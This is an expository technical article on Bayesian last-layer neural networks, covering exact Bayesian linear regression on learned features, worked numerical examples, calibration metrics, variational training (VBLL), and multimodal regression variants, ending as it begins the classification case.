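# Bayesian last-layer neural networks without sampling: how they work, how well calibrated they are, and how they relate to deep kernel models

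## What is a Bayesian last layer, and what does calibrated mean?

A neural network with a Bayesian last layer (BLL) has a probability distribution over the weights in its final layer, while training gives each weight in the hidden layers a single value. The hidden layers, together called the backbone, turn an input such as an image or a row of measurements into a list of numbers called features. The final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Fiedler and Lucia (2023) use this definition of a BLL network in *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer*.

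The distribution over the last layer's weights lets the network return an uncertainty with each prediction. This adds little computation, because the output is a weighted sum of the features and the probability calculation for a weighted sum often has an exact formula. Researchers have used these models to tune other learning systems, choose which data to label next, and guide learning by trial and error.

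### Why a single output is not enough

An ordinary neural network for regression (predicting a number) returns one number per input, with no indication of whether the training data contained thousands of similar inputs or none. A classifier's last step, the softmax function, converts one score per class into positive numbers that sum to one. These numbers come from one setting of the weights, so they don't show how much the predictions would change under other settings that fit the training data about as well. Those settings can disagree sharply about inputs far from the data.

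This disagreement is a form of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome itself. A hospital with records of only twelve patients over age ninety has a poor estimate of the typical recovery time in that group, and more records would improve it. But two patients with identical records may recover at different speeds, and more records of the same kind would not remove that variation.

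The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on which features we measure. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, points out that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a blood test might explain why the two patients differ. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey of the field, therefore calls the division a modelling convention. The terms became popular in machine learning after work by Gal, Kendall and others in 2016 and 2017, according to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), which criticises contradictions in their use.

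Epistemic uncertainty has several competing definitions. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, considers a learner that has narrowed its candidate models down to two. The learner's epistemic uncertainty can be as large as possible if it is defined as disagreement among the remaining models, but it is close to zero if it is defined as the number of models remaining. A third definition is based on how well the training data support the prediction. Epistemic uncertainty is simpler to define for a BLL used in regression, where one term of a formula measures how much the output varies across plausible settings of the last-layer weights.

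### Bayesian linear regression on fixed features

Suppose that training of the backbone is over, so that the features φ(x), a list of d numbers for each input x, no longer change. The model for the target y is

y = wᵀφ(x) + ε,

where w contains the d last-layer weights, wᵀφ(x) is the weighted sum of the features, and ε is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance σ². The calculation begins with a prior, a distribution over the weights before any data arrive. A standard choice treats the weights as independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance one, which amounts to a mild preference for small weights.

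Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior density of each candidate w by its likelihood, the probability of the observed targets if that w were correct. Let Φ be the matrix with one row of features for each of the N training points, and let y now stand for the column of their targets. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the product is

−½ wᵀw − ‖y − Φw‖² / (2σ²).

Both terms are quadratic in w, and a density whose logarithm is quadratic in this way is Gaussian. The squared terms in w, once collected, give the inverse of its covariance, and the linear terms then fix its mean. The posterior, meaning the distribution over the weights after the data have entered the calculation, therefore has covariance S and mean w̄:

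S = (I + ΦᵀΦ/σ²)⁻¹,

w̄ = SΦᵀy/σ².

*Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression* (Ober and Rasmussen, 2019) gives the same formulas with an adjustable prior variance α, so I/α replaces I.

To predict at a new input, the model averages over every possible w, weighted by the posterior. The result is the predictive distribution. In most Bayesian models this average requires random draws, but here the output is a linear function of Gaussian weights and so is itself Gaussian. The predictive distribution has

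mean w̄ᵀφ(x) and variance φ(x)ᵀSφ(x) + σ².

The term φᵀSφ is the epistemic variance and σ² is the aleatoric variance. Each training point adds φφᵀ/σ² to the inverse of S, so extra data can only lower φᵀSφ or leave it unchanged, while σ² stays the same. The targets do not appear in S, so with σ² fixed, the epistemic variance depends on the training inputs but not on the target values.

### Three data points, worked through

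For example, suppose the input is a single number z and the features are (1, z). The model is then a straight line whose intercept is the first weight and whose slope is the second. The data are z = −1, 0, 1 with targets y = −1, 0, 1, and the noise variance is σ² = 0.25.

The matrix Φ has rows (1, −1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Its product ΦᵀΦ has 3 and 2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because the inputs balance around zero. Division by 0.25 gives 12 and 8, and the prior adds 1 to each. So the inverse covariance is diag(13, 9) and

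S = diag(1/13, 1/9).

To find the mean, we divide Φᵀy = (0, 2) by 0.25 to get (0, 8), then multiply by S to get w̄ = (0, 8/9), or about (0, 0.889). Ordinary least squares would return a slope of 1, because the data lie exactly on a line with that slope. The prior has a weight of 1 and the data have a weight of 8, so the prior pulls the estimate slightly towards zero.

The variance before noise is φᵀSφ = 1/13 + z²/9. The table also gives the 95% interval, which is the mean ± 1.96 standard deviations, where the standard deviation includes the noise.

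| Input z | Predicted mean | Variance before noise | Variance with noise | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.33 | −1.12 to 1.12 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 1.08 | 1.33 | 0.41 to 4.92 |
| 10 | 8.89 | 11.19 | 11.44 | 2.26 to 15.52 |

Most of the uncertainty in the middle of the data is noise, but at z = 10 nearly all of it is epistemic. The slope has a posterior standard deviation of one third, so slopes of 0.56 and 1.22 are both quite compatible with the three points, and they predict 5.6 and 12.2 at z = 10. An ordinary network with this last layer would output only 8.89 (or 10 without the prior).

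A fourth measurement, at z = 3, would cut the variance before noise from 1.08 to 0.20 at that input and from 11.19 to 2.42 at z = 10. These reductions don't depend on the measured value, so we can compute them before taking the measurement, which makes such models attractive for deciding where to collect data.

All these figures assume that the straight line is right. If the true curve flattens out after z = 2, the interval at z = 10 may miss the true value badly, and the formula would give no sign of the error. *Bayesian Interpolation* (MacKay, 1992) gives an early example of how error bars depend on the model's assumptions. It fitted a curve built from 60 fixed bump-shaped functions to unevenly spaced data. The error bars widened where data were sparse, but not beside one point that lay far from the fitted curve. The model assigned low probability to sharp jumps, so it treated that point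 as an improbable outlier.

### What restricting the distribution to one layer saves

A fully Bayesian neural network has a distribution over all its weights. The hidden layers are nonlinear, so the posterior is no longer Gaussian and the integral that averages predictions over the weights has no closed form. The usual remedies are approximation and sampling.

One family, mean-field variational inference, gives every weight its own Gaussian and adjusts the means and variances by gradient descent. As Gillis and Trappenberg note, this doubles the number of trainable parameters. To make a prediction, the method draws the weights at random several times and averages the outputs, so thirty draws take about thirty passes through the network. The method also treats the weights as independent. A Gaussian that kept their correlations would need a covariance matrix with one row and one column per weight.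 For ten million weights, that is 10¹⁴ entries, or about 400 terabytes at four bytes each.

Markov chain Monte Carlo methods sample the posterior by moving through the space of weights. They approximate the posterior more faithfully but are even slower. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the version often treated as the reference, has to evaluate the whole training set to decide whether to accept a step. Gillis and Trappenberg report that approximations that need less computation have often been found to differ substantially from this reference.

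When only the last layer's weights have a distribution, a backbone with 512 features needs a 512 × 512 covariance matrix for a single output, which is about 262,000 entries, or one megabyte. Computing the variance φᵀSφ takes roughly as many multiplications, compared with billions for one pass through a large image network. Such a calculation is called sampling-free because a formula replaces the average over random draws of the weights. The term can apply to training, prediction or both, and a model that avoids sampling in one may need it in the other. Gaussian regression on fixed features avoids sampling in both. Classification is harder because the softmax prevents a closed-form solution.

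The drawback is that the model treats its features as if they were known exactly. Ober and Rasmussen partly defend this by arguing that a network's weights are highly redundant, so a distribution over some of them may be a tolerable substitute for a distribution over all of them. They conclude from their regression benchmarks that exact inference on a subset of the weights can do better than approximate inference on the full set. The main weakness, they note, is that training a backbone only to predict well does not favour features that are useful for estimating uncertainty away from the data.

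### Gaussian processes and kernels

The straight-line example describes uncertainty about two weights, but it could equally describe uncertainty about the line itself. A Gaussian process (GP) describes uncertainty about a function in this direct way. It is a distribution over functions in which any finite set of function values is jointly Gaussian. A mean function and a kernel determine it completely, where the kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance of the function's values at inputs x and x′. A popular kernel decreases with the distance between the inputs, so nearby inputs have similar outputs and distant ones are almost unrelated. For the line with standard Gaussian weights, the kernel is 1 + zz′. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, and k∗ the column of kernel values between a new input x∗ and each training input. With a mean function of zero, the formulas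 in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2026) reduce to a prediction for the function at x∗ with mean k∗ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y and variance k(x∗, x∗) − k∗ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k∗. The matrix K + σ²I is N × N, and the standard way to invert it takes a number of steps proportional to N³. Deep kernel learning places a GP of this kind on top of features from a neural network.

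### Where the method came from

Bayesian regression on fixed functions is much older than deep learning. In *Bayesian Interpolation*, MacKay used a framework he credits to Stephen Gull and John Skilling to set the strength of the prior and the noise level from the data. With fixed functions, the Gaussian posterior is exact for any given prior strength and noise level, but using only the most probable pair of values instead of averaging over all pairs is an approximation. *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (MacKay, 1992), a companion paper, extended the approach to neural networks, whose functions adapt during training, and obtained error bars on both the weights and the outputs. For these networks, the Gaussian posterior is an approximation around the best weights found.

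The restriction to the last layer appeared in several papers between 2008 and 2014, but the version that most later work cites came from Bayesian optimisation. This method searches for good settings of a slow procedure by fitting a fast probabilistic model to the trials so far and using it to pick the next setting. The usual model was a Gaussian process, whose computation grows with the cube of the number of trials. This became prohibitive once many trials could run in parallel. In *Scalable Bayesian Optimization Using Deep Neural Networks*, Snoek, Rippel and colleagues (2015) trained a small network with three hidden layers of about 50 units in the ordinary way, then replaced its output layer with Bayesian linear regression. The matrix to invert now had about 50 rows however many trials there were, and the total computation grew only linearly with the number of trials.

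Their experiments also showed that the uncertainty estimates depend heavily on the features. With rectified linear units, the standard nonlinearity, outputs can grow without limit. The uncertainty estimates could then become extremely large, and the search explored too much. They instead used tanh, whose outputs are bounded.

The name "Neural Linear" comes from *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018), which compared methods for tasks in which a program repeatedly chooses an action and sees only the reward for that action. The Neural Linear method applied Bayesian linear regression to the output of the network's last hidden layer. It updated the regression after every observation but retrained the network only occasionally, which is possible because the two parts are separate. "Neural linear" and "Bayesian last layer" now refer to much the same model. *Variational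 Bayesian Last Layers* (Harrison, Willes and Snoek, 2024) introduced a sampling-free way to train the backbone and the last-layer distribution together.

### How to measure calibration

An uncertainty estimate is useful only if it is about the right size. A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its chosen class. The classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct, so of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this as P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1. A stricter definition requires the same match for the entire list of class probabilities.

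No finite test set contains enough predictions at each exact confidence to check the equation directly. The expected calibration error (ECE) therefore sorts the n test predictions into bins B₁, …, B_M by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/n) · |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|.

Suppose a two-class classifier makes twenty predictions. Ten have confidence 0.9, and seven of these are correct. The other ten have confidence 0.6, and eight are correct. With each group in its own bin, the classifier is overconfident by 0.2 in the first and underconfident by 0.2 in the second, so the ECE is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.2. If we merge the bins, mean confidence is 0.75 and accuracy is 15/20 = 0.75, so the ECE falls to zero although no prediction has changed. ECE therefore depends on the choice of bins. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting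 the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, warn that ECE estimators can be strongly biased, and they checked their findings against several variants.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL), which needs no bins, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between each class's predicted probability and its target, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, then averages this sum over the test cases. Lower is better for both. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that predicting the true probabilities gives the best expected score. A confident mistake can raise NLL without limit as p approaches zero, but the Brier score of a single prediction cannot exceed 2.

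The next table gives scores for three sets of confidences on the same twenty predictions. The original two groups are in separate bins whenever their confidences differ.

| Confidence in the group with 7 of 10 correct | Confidence in the group with 8 of 10 correct | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.678 | 0.450 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.562 | 0.375 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.556 | 0.370 |

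ECE measures only calibration, so it gives the last two rows the same score. NLL and the Brier score are better for the last row because its confidences also distinguish the easier group from the harder one. Both metrics depend on calibration, this ability to discriminate, and accuracy, so a better NLL alone does not show better calibration.

Guo and colleagues used these measures to show that a more accurate network can be less well calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the average confidence of an old five-layer network closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can still reduce the training NLL by raising its confidence. Late in one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27%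 while the test NLL got worse. They recommend temperature scaling, which divides all of a classifier's scores by one constant fitted on held-out data. This doesn't change the accuracy because the classes stay in the same order.

Overconfidence is less typical of newer networks. Minderer and colleagues measured the calibration of 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that the most recent, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. These models kept their advantage after temperature scaling, and their calibration worsened more slowly on corrupted images. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that ConvNeXt, a family of newer models, was underconfident even under severe changes in the data. An underconfident model can lose some accuracy before its confidence becomes too high, which may partly explain why calibration error on shifted real-world images fell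 for newer models and rose for older ones. It is therefore fairer to compare a BLL classifier with a recent backbone after temperature scaling than with an overconfident network from 2017, which is easier to beat on calibration.

For regression, the direct check on calibration is interval coverage, the share of test targets that fall inside the stated intervals. About 95% of targets should fall inside 95% intervals. Interval width matters too, because a model could reach 95% coverage overall with intervals that are too wide on familiar inputs and too narrow on unfamiliar ones. NLL also applies to regression, with a probability density in place of a probability. At z = 3 in the straight-line example, a true value of 5 has an NLL of 3.1 under the full predictive distribution. If the model leaves out the epistemic variance and keeps only the noise variance of 0.25, the NLL is 11.1. But if the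 true value were 3, close to the predicted mean, the narrower distribution would score better, 0.45 against 1.10, so NLL computed on a few test points can favor an overconfident model by chance.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a less demanding test than calibration. An OOD input is of a kind absent from the training data, such as a photograph of a shoe given to a classifier of handwritten digits. The tester gives every input an uncertainty score and reports the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the straight-line example, the variances before noise are 0.19, 0.08 and 0.19 at the three training inputs, compared with 1.08 and 11.19 at z = 3 and z = 10, so the AUROC is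 1. Dividing all five variances by 100 leaves the AUROC at 1, because it depends only on ranking. But the 95% interval at z = 10 shrinks from 2.26–15.52 to 7.71–10.07, which excludes 12.2, the value predicted by a slope of 1.22, only one original standard deviation above the mean.

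## How does the method work when the output is a number?

The formulas for S and w̄ give the exact posterior once the features are fixed, so the hard part of regression is learning the features. Snoek and colleagues used the simplest approach, which is to take the features from an ordinary network trained on squared error. Features trained only to predict well can be poor for estimating uncertainty, so other methods train the backbone on an objective that includes the uncertainty in the last layer.

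### Training on the exact marginal likelihood

The standard objective of this kind is the marginal likelihood, the probability density of the training targets after averaging over every possible setting of the last-layer weights. With the same prior as before, its logarithm is

log p(y) = −(N/2) log(2πσ²) − ‖y − Φw̄‖²/(2σ²) − ½‖w̄‖² − ½ log det(S⁻¹).

The second and third terms are highest when the features fit the targets closely with small weights. The last term penalises flexibility. As the training features become larger and point in more directions, the model can fit many other sets of targets as well, and the determinant of S⁻¹ grows. For the straight line through three points, the first term is −0.68, the next two add up to −0.44, and the determinant term is −2.38, so the log marginal likelihood is −3.50.

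Networks normally learn from mini-batches, small random subsets of the data. The loss is a sum with one term per example, so the average loss over a mini-batch and its gradient are unbiased estimates of their values over the whole dataset. The log marginal likelihood is not a sum of terms that each depend on a single example, because it includes the log determinant of S⁻¹. S⁻¹ is I plus a sum over all the examples, and the log determinant of a sum is not the sum of the log determinants.

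In the three-point example, the true value of log det(S⁻¹) is log 117 = 4.76. Suppose we estimate it from one randomly chosen point, counted three times to stand in for the full set. The point z = 0 gives log 13 = 2.56 and the points z = ±1 each give log 25 = 3.22, so the average estimate is 3.00, which is 1.76 too low. Such estimates are never too high on average, because the log determinant is concave.

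An exact alternative goes through the data in order, updating the posterior after each mini-batch and scoring how well the updated posterior predicts the next one. The gradient must pass back through every update, which rules out training at scale, as Harrison and colleagues point out. The exact objective can also overfit when the features are flexible.

### Making the last-layer mean a free variable

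Even on a small dataset, the formula w̄ = SΦᵀy/σ² puts a matrix inverse inside the objective, which makes the gradient slow to compute and prone to numerical error. In *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer*, Fiedler and Lucia remove the inverse by treating w̄ as trainable weights. They prove that this does not change the solution. Only the two fit terms contain w̄, and for any given features their sum is largest exactly when w̄ satisfies the formula. In the three-point example, moving w̄ from (0, 8/9) to the least-squares answer (0, 1) lowers this sum from −0.44 to −0.50, so gradient ascent would move w̄ back toward (0, 8/9).

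The determinant still depends on all the data, so each gradient step needs the whole training set. The method therefore suits small problems, such as learning a model of a machine in order to control it.

Fiedler and Lucia also give the epistemic variance a geometric meaning. Imagine building the features of a new input as a weighted combination of the training inputs' features, with weights that sum to one. The cost is the sum of the squared weights, plus α times the squared length of whatever the combination fails to reproduce. The lowest possible cost equals φᵀSφ/σ², where α is the ratio of the prior variance of the weights to the noise variance. (The result assumes a flat prior on the constant term.)

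This explains why training gives a poor value of α for unfamiliar inputs. If a feature is zero at every training input, its weight keeps the prior variance. If that feature equals 2 at a new input, it adds 4 to the epistemic variance there when the prior variance is 1, and 40 when the prior variance is 10. Yet the training targets are equally probable in both cases. Fiedler and Lucia therefore train the network first, then choose α again to give the best predictions on validation data. The validation set has to include inputs beyond the training range, because α has little effect within that range.

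They tested the procedure on a synthetic problem with one input and two outputs. The network estimated the noise standard deviations as 0.051 and 0.17; the true values were 0.05 and 0.2. On test data that required extrapolation, the NLL was 18.14 before they adjusted α on validation data and 1.83 afterwards. When they trained the features on squared error instead of the marginal likelihood, the NLL was 19.20 before the adjustment and 1.95 afterwards. Nearly all the improvement therefore comes from adjusting α, and little comes from training on the marginal likelihood. A fully Bayesian network trained by variational inference had an NLL of 2.30 without a comparable adjustment, which is much better than either last-layer model before α was adjusted.

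### Deriving a bound that splits into mini-batches

Harrison and colleagues solve the mini-batch problem with variational inference, which replaces a difficult average with an optimisation. In their method, the variational Bayesian last layer (VBLL), w̄ and S are trainable and define a Gaussian q(w), called the variational posterior. This Gaussian starts as a guess and moves towards the true posterior during training.

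The derivation begins by rewriting the marginal likelihood as an average over q instead of the prior p:

log p(y) = log E_q[ p(y | w) p(w) / q(w) ].

The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

log p(y) ≥ E_q[log p(y | w)] − KL(q‖p).

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under q of log(q/p). It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound (ELBO).

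Given w, the targets are independent, so log p(y | w) is a sum over examples. Each example contributes

−½ log(2πσ²) − (yᵢ − wᵀφᵢ)²/(2σ²).

Only the squared error depends on w. Under q, the output wᵀφᵢ has mean w̄ᵀφᵢ and variance φᵢᵀSφᵢ, and the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance:

E_q[(yᵢ − wᵀφᵢ)²] = (yᵢ − w̄ᵀφᵢ)² + φᵢᵀSφᵢ.

This step removes the need for random draws of w. Substituting it and dividing by N gives the VBLL objective for regression:

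(1/N) log p(y) ≥ (1/N) Σᵢ [ log N(yᵢ | w̄ᵀφᵢ, σ²) − φᵢᵀSφᵢ/(2σ²) ] − KL(q‖p)/N.

The first term is the Gaussian log-likelihood of an ordinary network with last-layer weights w̄. The second penalizes uncertainty at each training input, and the KL term penalizes moving away from the prior. The sum over examples is now outside every logarithm that involves the data, so a mini-batch gives an unbiased estimate of the objective. Harrison and colleagues note that Watson and colleagues developed a similar objective for regression in 2021.

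We can check the formula at z = 1, y = 1, using the exact posterior as q. The predicted mean is 0.889 and the epistemic variance is 0.188. The log-likelihood at w̄ is −0.250, and subtracting the variance term, 0.188/0.5 = 0.376, gives −0.627. To check this independently, we can replace the Gaussian over outputs with two equally likely values one standard deviation either side of the mean, 1.323 and 0.455. These have the same mean and variance as the Gaussian, so they give the same average squared error. Their log-likelihoods are −0.434 and −0.819, which also average to −0.627.

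The three points together contribute −1.63 and the KL divergence is 1.87, so the bound is −3.50, equal to the log marginal likelihood found earlier. In general, the bound falls below the log marginal likelihood by the KL divergence from q to the true posterior. Halving S while keeping the same mean, for example, would lower the bound by 0.19. Setting the derivative of the bound with respect to S to zero gives S⁻¹ = I + ΦᵀΦ/σ², the inverse covariance of the exact posterior. So for fixed features, a fully optimised VBLL has the same objective value and predictions as the exact method.

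### Covariance, cost and priors

A covariance matrix S must be symmetric and never produce a negative variance, but a gradient step on its entries could break either rule. Harrison and colleagues therefore train a Cholesky factor of S, a lower-triangular matrix P with S = PPᵀ. They write each diagonal entry of P as exp(pₖ) to keep it positive. In the three-point example, P is diagonal with entries 0.277 and 0.333.

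This choice also makes every term cheap. The epistemic variance φᵀSφ is the squared length of Pᵀφ, which takes about d² operations, and log det S is twice the sum of the pₖ. With a standard Gaussian prior,

KL(q‖p) = ½ (tr S + ‖w̄‖² − d − log det S),

where tr S, the sum of the diagonal of S, equals the sum of the squared entries of P. Nothing requires an inverse. With 512 features, P has 131,328 trainable entries, and a mini-batch of 32 takes about 8 million multiplications for the variances. On a dataset of 100,000 examples, the exact objective takes about 26 billion to form ΦᵀΦ, and the backbone must also process every example before each step. A diagonal S would cut the cost from d² to d but lose the correlations between weights.

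The standard Gaussian prior on w suits targets on a scale of about one, so users normally rescale the targets first. The noise variance σ² has an inverse-Wishart prior, a standard distribution for covariance matrices. With a single output and the settings that Harrison and colleagues used for regression, this prior's density peaks at σ² = 1/3 and falls towards zero as σ² approaches zero, which penalizes very small noise estimates. A Gaussian prior on the backbone's weights is equivalent to weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. All the prior terms carry the factor 1/N, so they matter less as the dataset grows.

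Practitioners often multiply the KL term by a further constant λ, which directly changes the uncertainty. The best S⁻¹ becomes I + ΦᵀΦ/(λσ²), so λ = 0.1 has the same effect on S as counting every example ten times. In the three-point example, this would reduce the epistemic variance at z = 10 from 11.19 to 1.24. If a programmer mistakenly divides the KL term by the mini-batch size instead of N, the model learns far too little from the data and its predictions are too uncertain.

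### The training procedure

The steps for a single output are:

1. Choose starting values for the backbone's weights, w̄, P and σ².
2. Draw a mini-batch of B examples and compute their features φᵢ.
3. For each example, compute the error eᵢ = yᵢ − w̄ᵀφᵢ and the epistemic variance vᵢ = ‖Pᵀφᵢ‖².
4. Average ½ log(2πσ²) + (eᵢ² + vᵢ)/(2σ²) over the mini-batch.
5. Add the KL divergence, minus the log prior densities of σ² and the backbone's weights, all divided by N.
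6. Compute the gradient of this loss, limit its size, and update every trainable quantity.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until performance on validation data stops improving.
8. For a new input, return the mean w̄ᵀφ and the variance ‖Pᵀφ‖² + σ².

The limit in step 6, known as gradient clipping, matters because the loss divides the errors by σ². As the estimate of σ² shrinks late in training, a small change in the features can produce a very large gradient. Harrison and colleagues found that clipping was necessary and sufficient to keep training stable. They also found that two optimisers, stochastic gradient descent with momentum and AdamW, gave different uncertainties far from the data. The bound does not explain this difference. The training data constrain the features only near the training inputs, so the path an optimiser takes can affect what the network does elsewhere.

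### Joint training or a frozen backbone

In joint training, all the steps apply as written. The variance term then also affects the features, because the backbone can lower vᵢ by moving training inputs towards directions in which the last layer's uncertainty is already low. The determinant has the same effect in the exact objective. Fiedler and Lucia argue that it pushes the training features into fewer dimensions, which leaves other directions available for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

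The alternative is to train the backbone in any ordinary way, freeze it, and fit only w̄, P and σ². This suits a model that is already trained. Harrison and colleagues suggest starting w̄ at the weights of the original last layer. In Lightning UQ Box's software tutorial, *Variational Bayesian Last Layer (VBLL) Regression*, the freeze_backbone argument switches between the two approaches. Other settings control the weight of the KL term and whether S is diagonal or dense.

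With a frozen backbone and a single Gaussian output, the variational method has little advantage, because the exact posterior for any σ² can be computed from ΦᵀΦ and Φᵀy, which take one pass through the data to add up. Harrison and colleagues prefer to predict with the variational posterior because the exact one may be badly calibrated when the model's assumptions fail. But with an unscaled KL term, the two posteriors are the same once training has converged, so any benefit must come from incomplete convergence.

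### What a Gaussian output cannot express

The predictive distribution is a single Gaussian at every input, however good the features are, so it cannot be skewed or have several peaks or heavy tails. Its noise variance σ² is also the same everywhere. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1 for half of the inputs and 3 for the other half. Fitting a single σ² would give a standard deviation of about 2.24. The model's 95% intervals would cover nearly all the targets in the low-noise half but only 86% in the high-noise half.

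A Gaussian fails worse when the true distribution has multiple peaks. If half of a video's viewers leave at once and the other half watch to the end, the best-fitting Gaussian for the fraction watched has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. Its density is highest at 0.5, where there are no viewers. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026), a paper from Google and Google DeepMind, calls this peak a "Ghost Value". The Gaussian also places 32% of its probability below 0 or above 1. More data would not help, because the error comes from assuming a Gaussian shape.

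### Quantiles and bins in place of a Gaussian

The 2026 paper keeps the Gaussian distribution over last-layer weights but replaces the Gaussian distribution of targets. It offers two versions. QR-VBLL predicts quantiles, and CR-VBLL divides the target's range into bins and predicts a probability for each. (QR stands for quantile regression and CR for classification restoration.)

A quantile at level κ is a value that the target falls below with probability κ. Quantile regression estimates it by minimizing the pinball loss, which multiplies the absolute error by κ when the target is above the prediction and by 1 − κ when it is below. At κ = 0.9, a prediction that is too low adds nine times as much loss as one that is too high by the same amount, so the best prediction has 90% of targets below it. To fit this into a variational bound, the method treats the loss as the negative logarithm of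 an asymmetric Laplace density, which decays exponentially at a different rate on each side of its peak.

The bound needs the average pinball loss over q. Write e for the error at w̄ and s² for φᵀSφ, and let G and g be the cumulative distribution and density of a standard Gaussian. The average has a closed form:

e (κ − 1 + G(e/s)) + s g(e/s).

For the median (κ = 0.5) with e = 1 and s = 1, this loss is 0.58, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary loss. With e = 0, it is 0.40 instead of zero. As in the Gaussian bound, uncertainty at the training inputs increases the loss. The experiments used 100 quantile levels and interpolated between them to produce a full distribution. The method estimates aleatoric variance from the spread of the predicted quantiles. The variance of the Laplace density does not describe the noise in the data, because that density is used only to obtain the pinball loss.

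CR-VBLL used 40 bins in the experiments. All the bins share the same S because they are neighbouring intervals of one quantity. As φᵀSφ grows, the bin probabilities become more even. The training bound and the predictions are approximations because the average of the softmax has no exact formula. In both versions, the backbone limits how much each layer can stretch or shrink distances between inputs, and passes the raw inputs directly to the last layer.

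The evaluation used two short-video datasets, WeChat and KuaiRec, and a ride-sharing dataset from Uber. For the video datasets, the target is the fraction of a video watched. To compare the methods on the same scale, the evaluation divided each target range into ten equal bins and computed NLL from the probability each model gave to the correct bin. A model that gave every bin a probability of 10% would score 2.303. The table shows means over five runs. A mixture density network predicts a weighted sum of Gaussians, and SNGP places an approximate Gaussian process on a distance-preserving backbone.

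| Method | WeChat NLL | KuaiRec NLL | Uber NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gaussian network | 2.166 | 1.507 | 2.677 |
| Gaussian VBLL | 2.171 | 1.518 | 3.311 |
| Mixture density network | 1.952 | 1.294 | 4.008 |
| Quantiles, no Bayesian layer | 2.032 | 1.394 | 2.373 |
| QR-VBLL | 1.962 | 1.372 | 1.783 |
| Bins, no Bayesian layer | 1.920 | 1.398 | 2.533 |
| Bins with SNGP | 1.938 | 1.387 | 1.789 |
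| CR-VBLL | 1.919 | 1.387 | 1.784 |
| Ensemble of five bin networks | 1.898 | 1.388 | 2.331 |

On Uber, the Gaussian VBLL did worse than the uniform guess, and its ECE was 0.104, compared with 0.008 for QR-VBLL and 0.007 for CR-VBLL. The Bayesian last layer therefore did not compensate for the wrong output distribution. The mixture density network was the best model on KuaiRec and the worst on Uber, while the two new methods did reasonably well on all three datasets.

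The Bayesian layer's contribution to this improvement varies. On WeChat, switching from a Gaussian to bins lowered NLL by about 0.25, and adding the VBLL lowered it by another 0.001, which is less than the variation between runs. On Uber, NLL fell much more, from 2.533 to 1.784, but SNGP gained almost as much with a similar backbone. An experiment on KuaiRec also suggests that the backbone contributes to the improvement. Without the raw inputs in the last layer, QR-VBLL and plain quantile regression had almost the same NLL (1.404 and 1.405), and QR-VBLL did better only when both had them.

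*Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* recommends bins for targets with sharp, separate peaks and quantiles for smooth or heavy-tailed targets, but users must choose between them for each dataset. Both methods handle only one output at a time.

The epistemic variance did behave as intended on WeChat, where it was highest for users with fewer than 20 interactions and fell as their histories grew. The paper also used it to choose which examples to label, starting from 20% of the training data. Ranking examples by epistemic variance plus a tenth of the aleatoric variance gave an NLL of 2.021 with 560,000 labels, compared with 2.026 for 800,000 labels chosen at random. Ranking by epistemic variance alone gave 2.028. These differences are small, given standard deviations of 0.002 to 0.006 across runs, but the combined ranking matched random selection with 30%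 fewer labels.

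## How is the last-layer posterior found for a classifier?

A classifier with K classes has K weight vectors in its last layer. Each vector wₖ gives an input x a score (logit) zₖ = wₖᵀφ(x), and the softmax converts the scores into probabilities, exp(zₖ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Fixing the features makes the posterior exactly Gaussian in regression but not in classification, so every method must either approximate the posterior or change the model. Last-layer Laplace and discriminative VBLL keep the softmax layer and approximate the posterior over its weights. Generative VBLL and IBProbit replace that layer with a model that is easier to handle.

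### Why the softmax breaks the calculation

With a standard Gaussian prior on every weight, the log posterior is, apart from a constant,

−½ Σₖ ‖wₖ‖² + Σᵢ [ w_yᵀφᵢ − log Σₖ exp(wₖᵀφᵢ) ],

where y is the true class of example i. The prior is quadratic in the weights and the score of the true class is linear, as in a Gaussian. The last term, the log-sum-exp, is neither, so the posterior is not Gaussian and no formula gives its mean, its covariance or the constant that makes it integrate to one.

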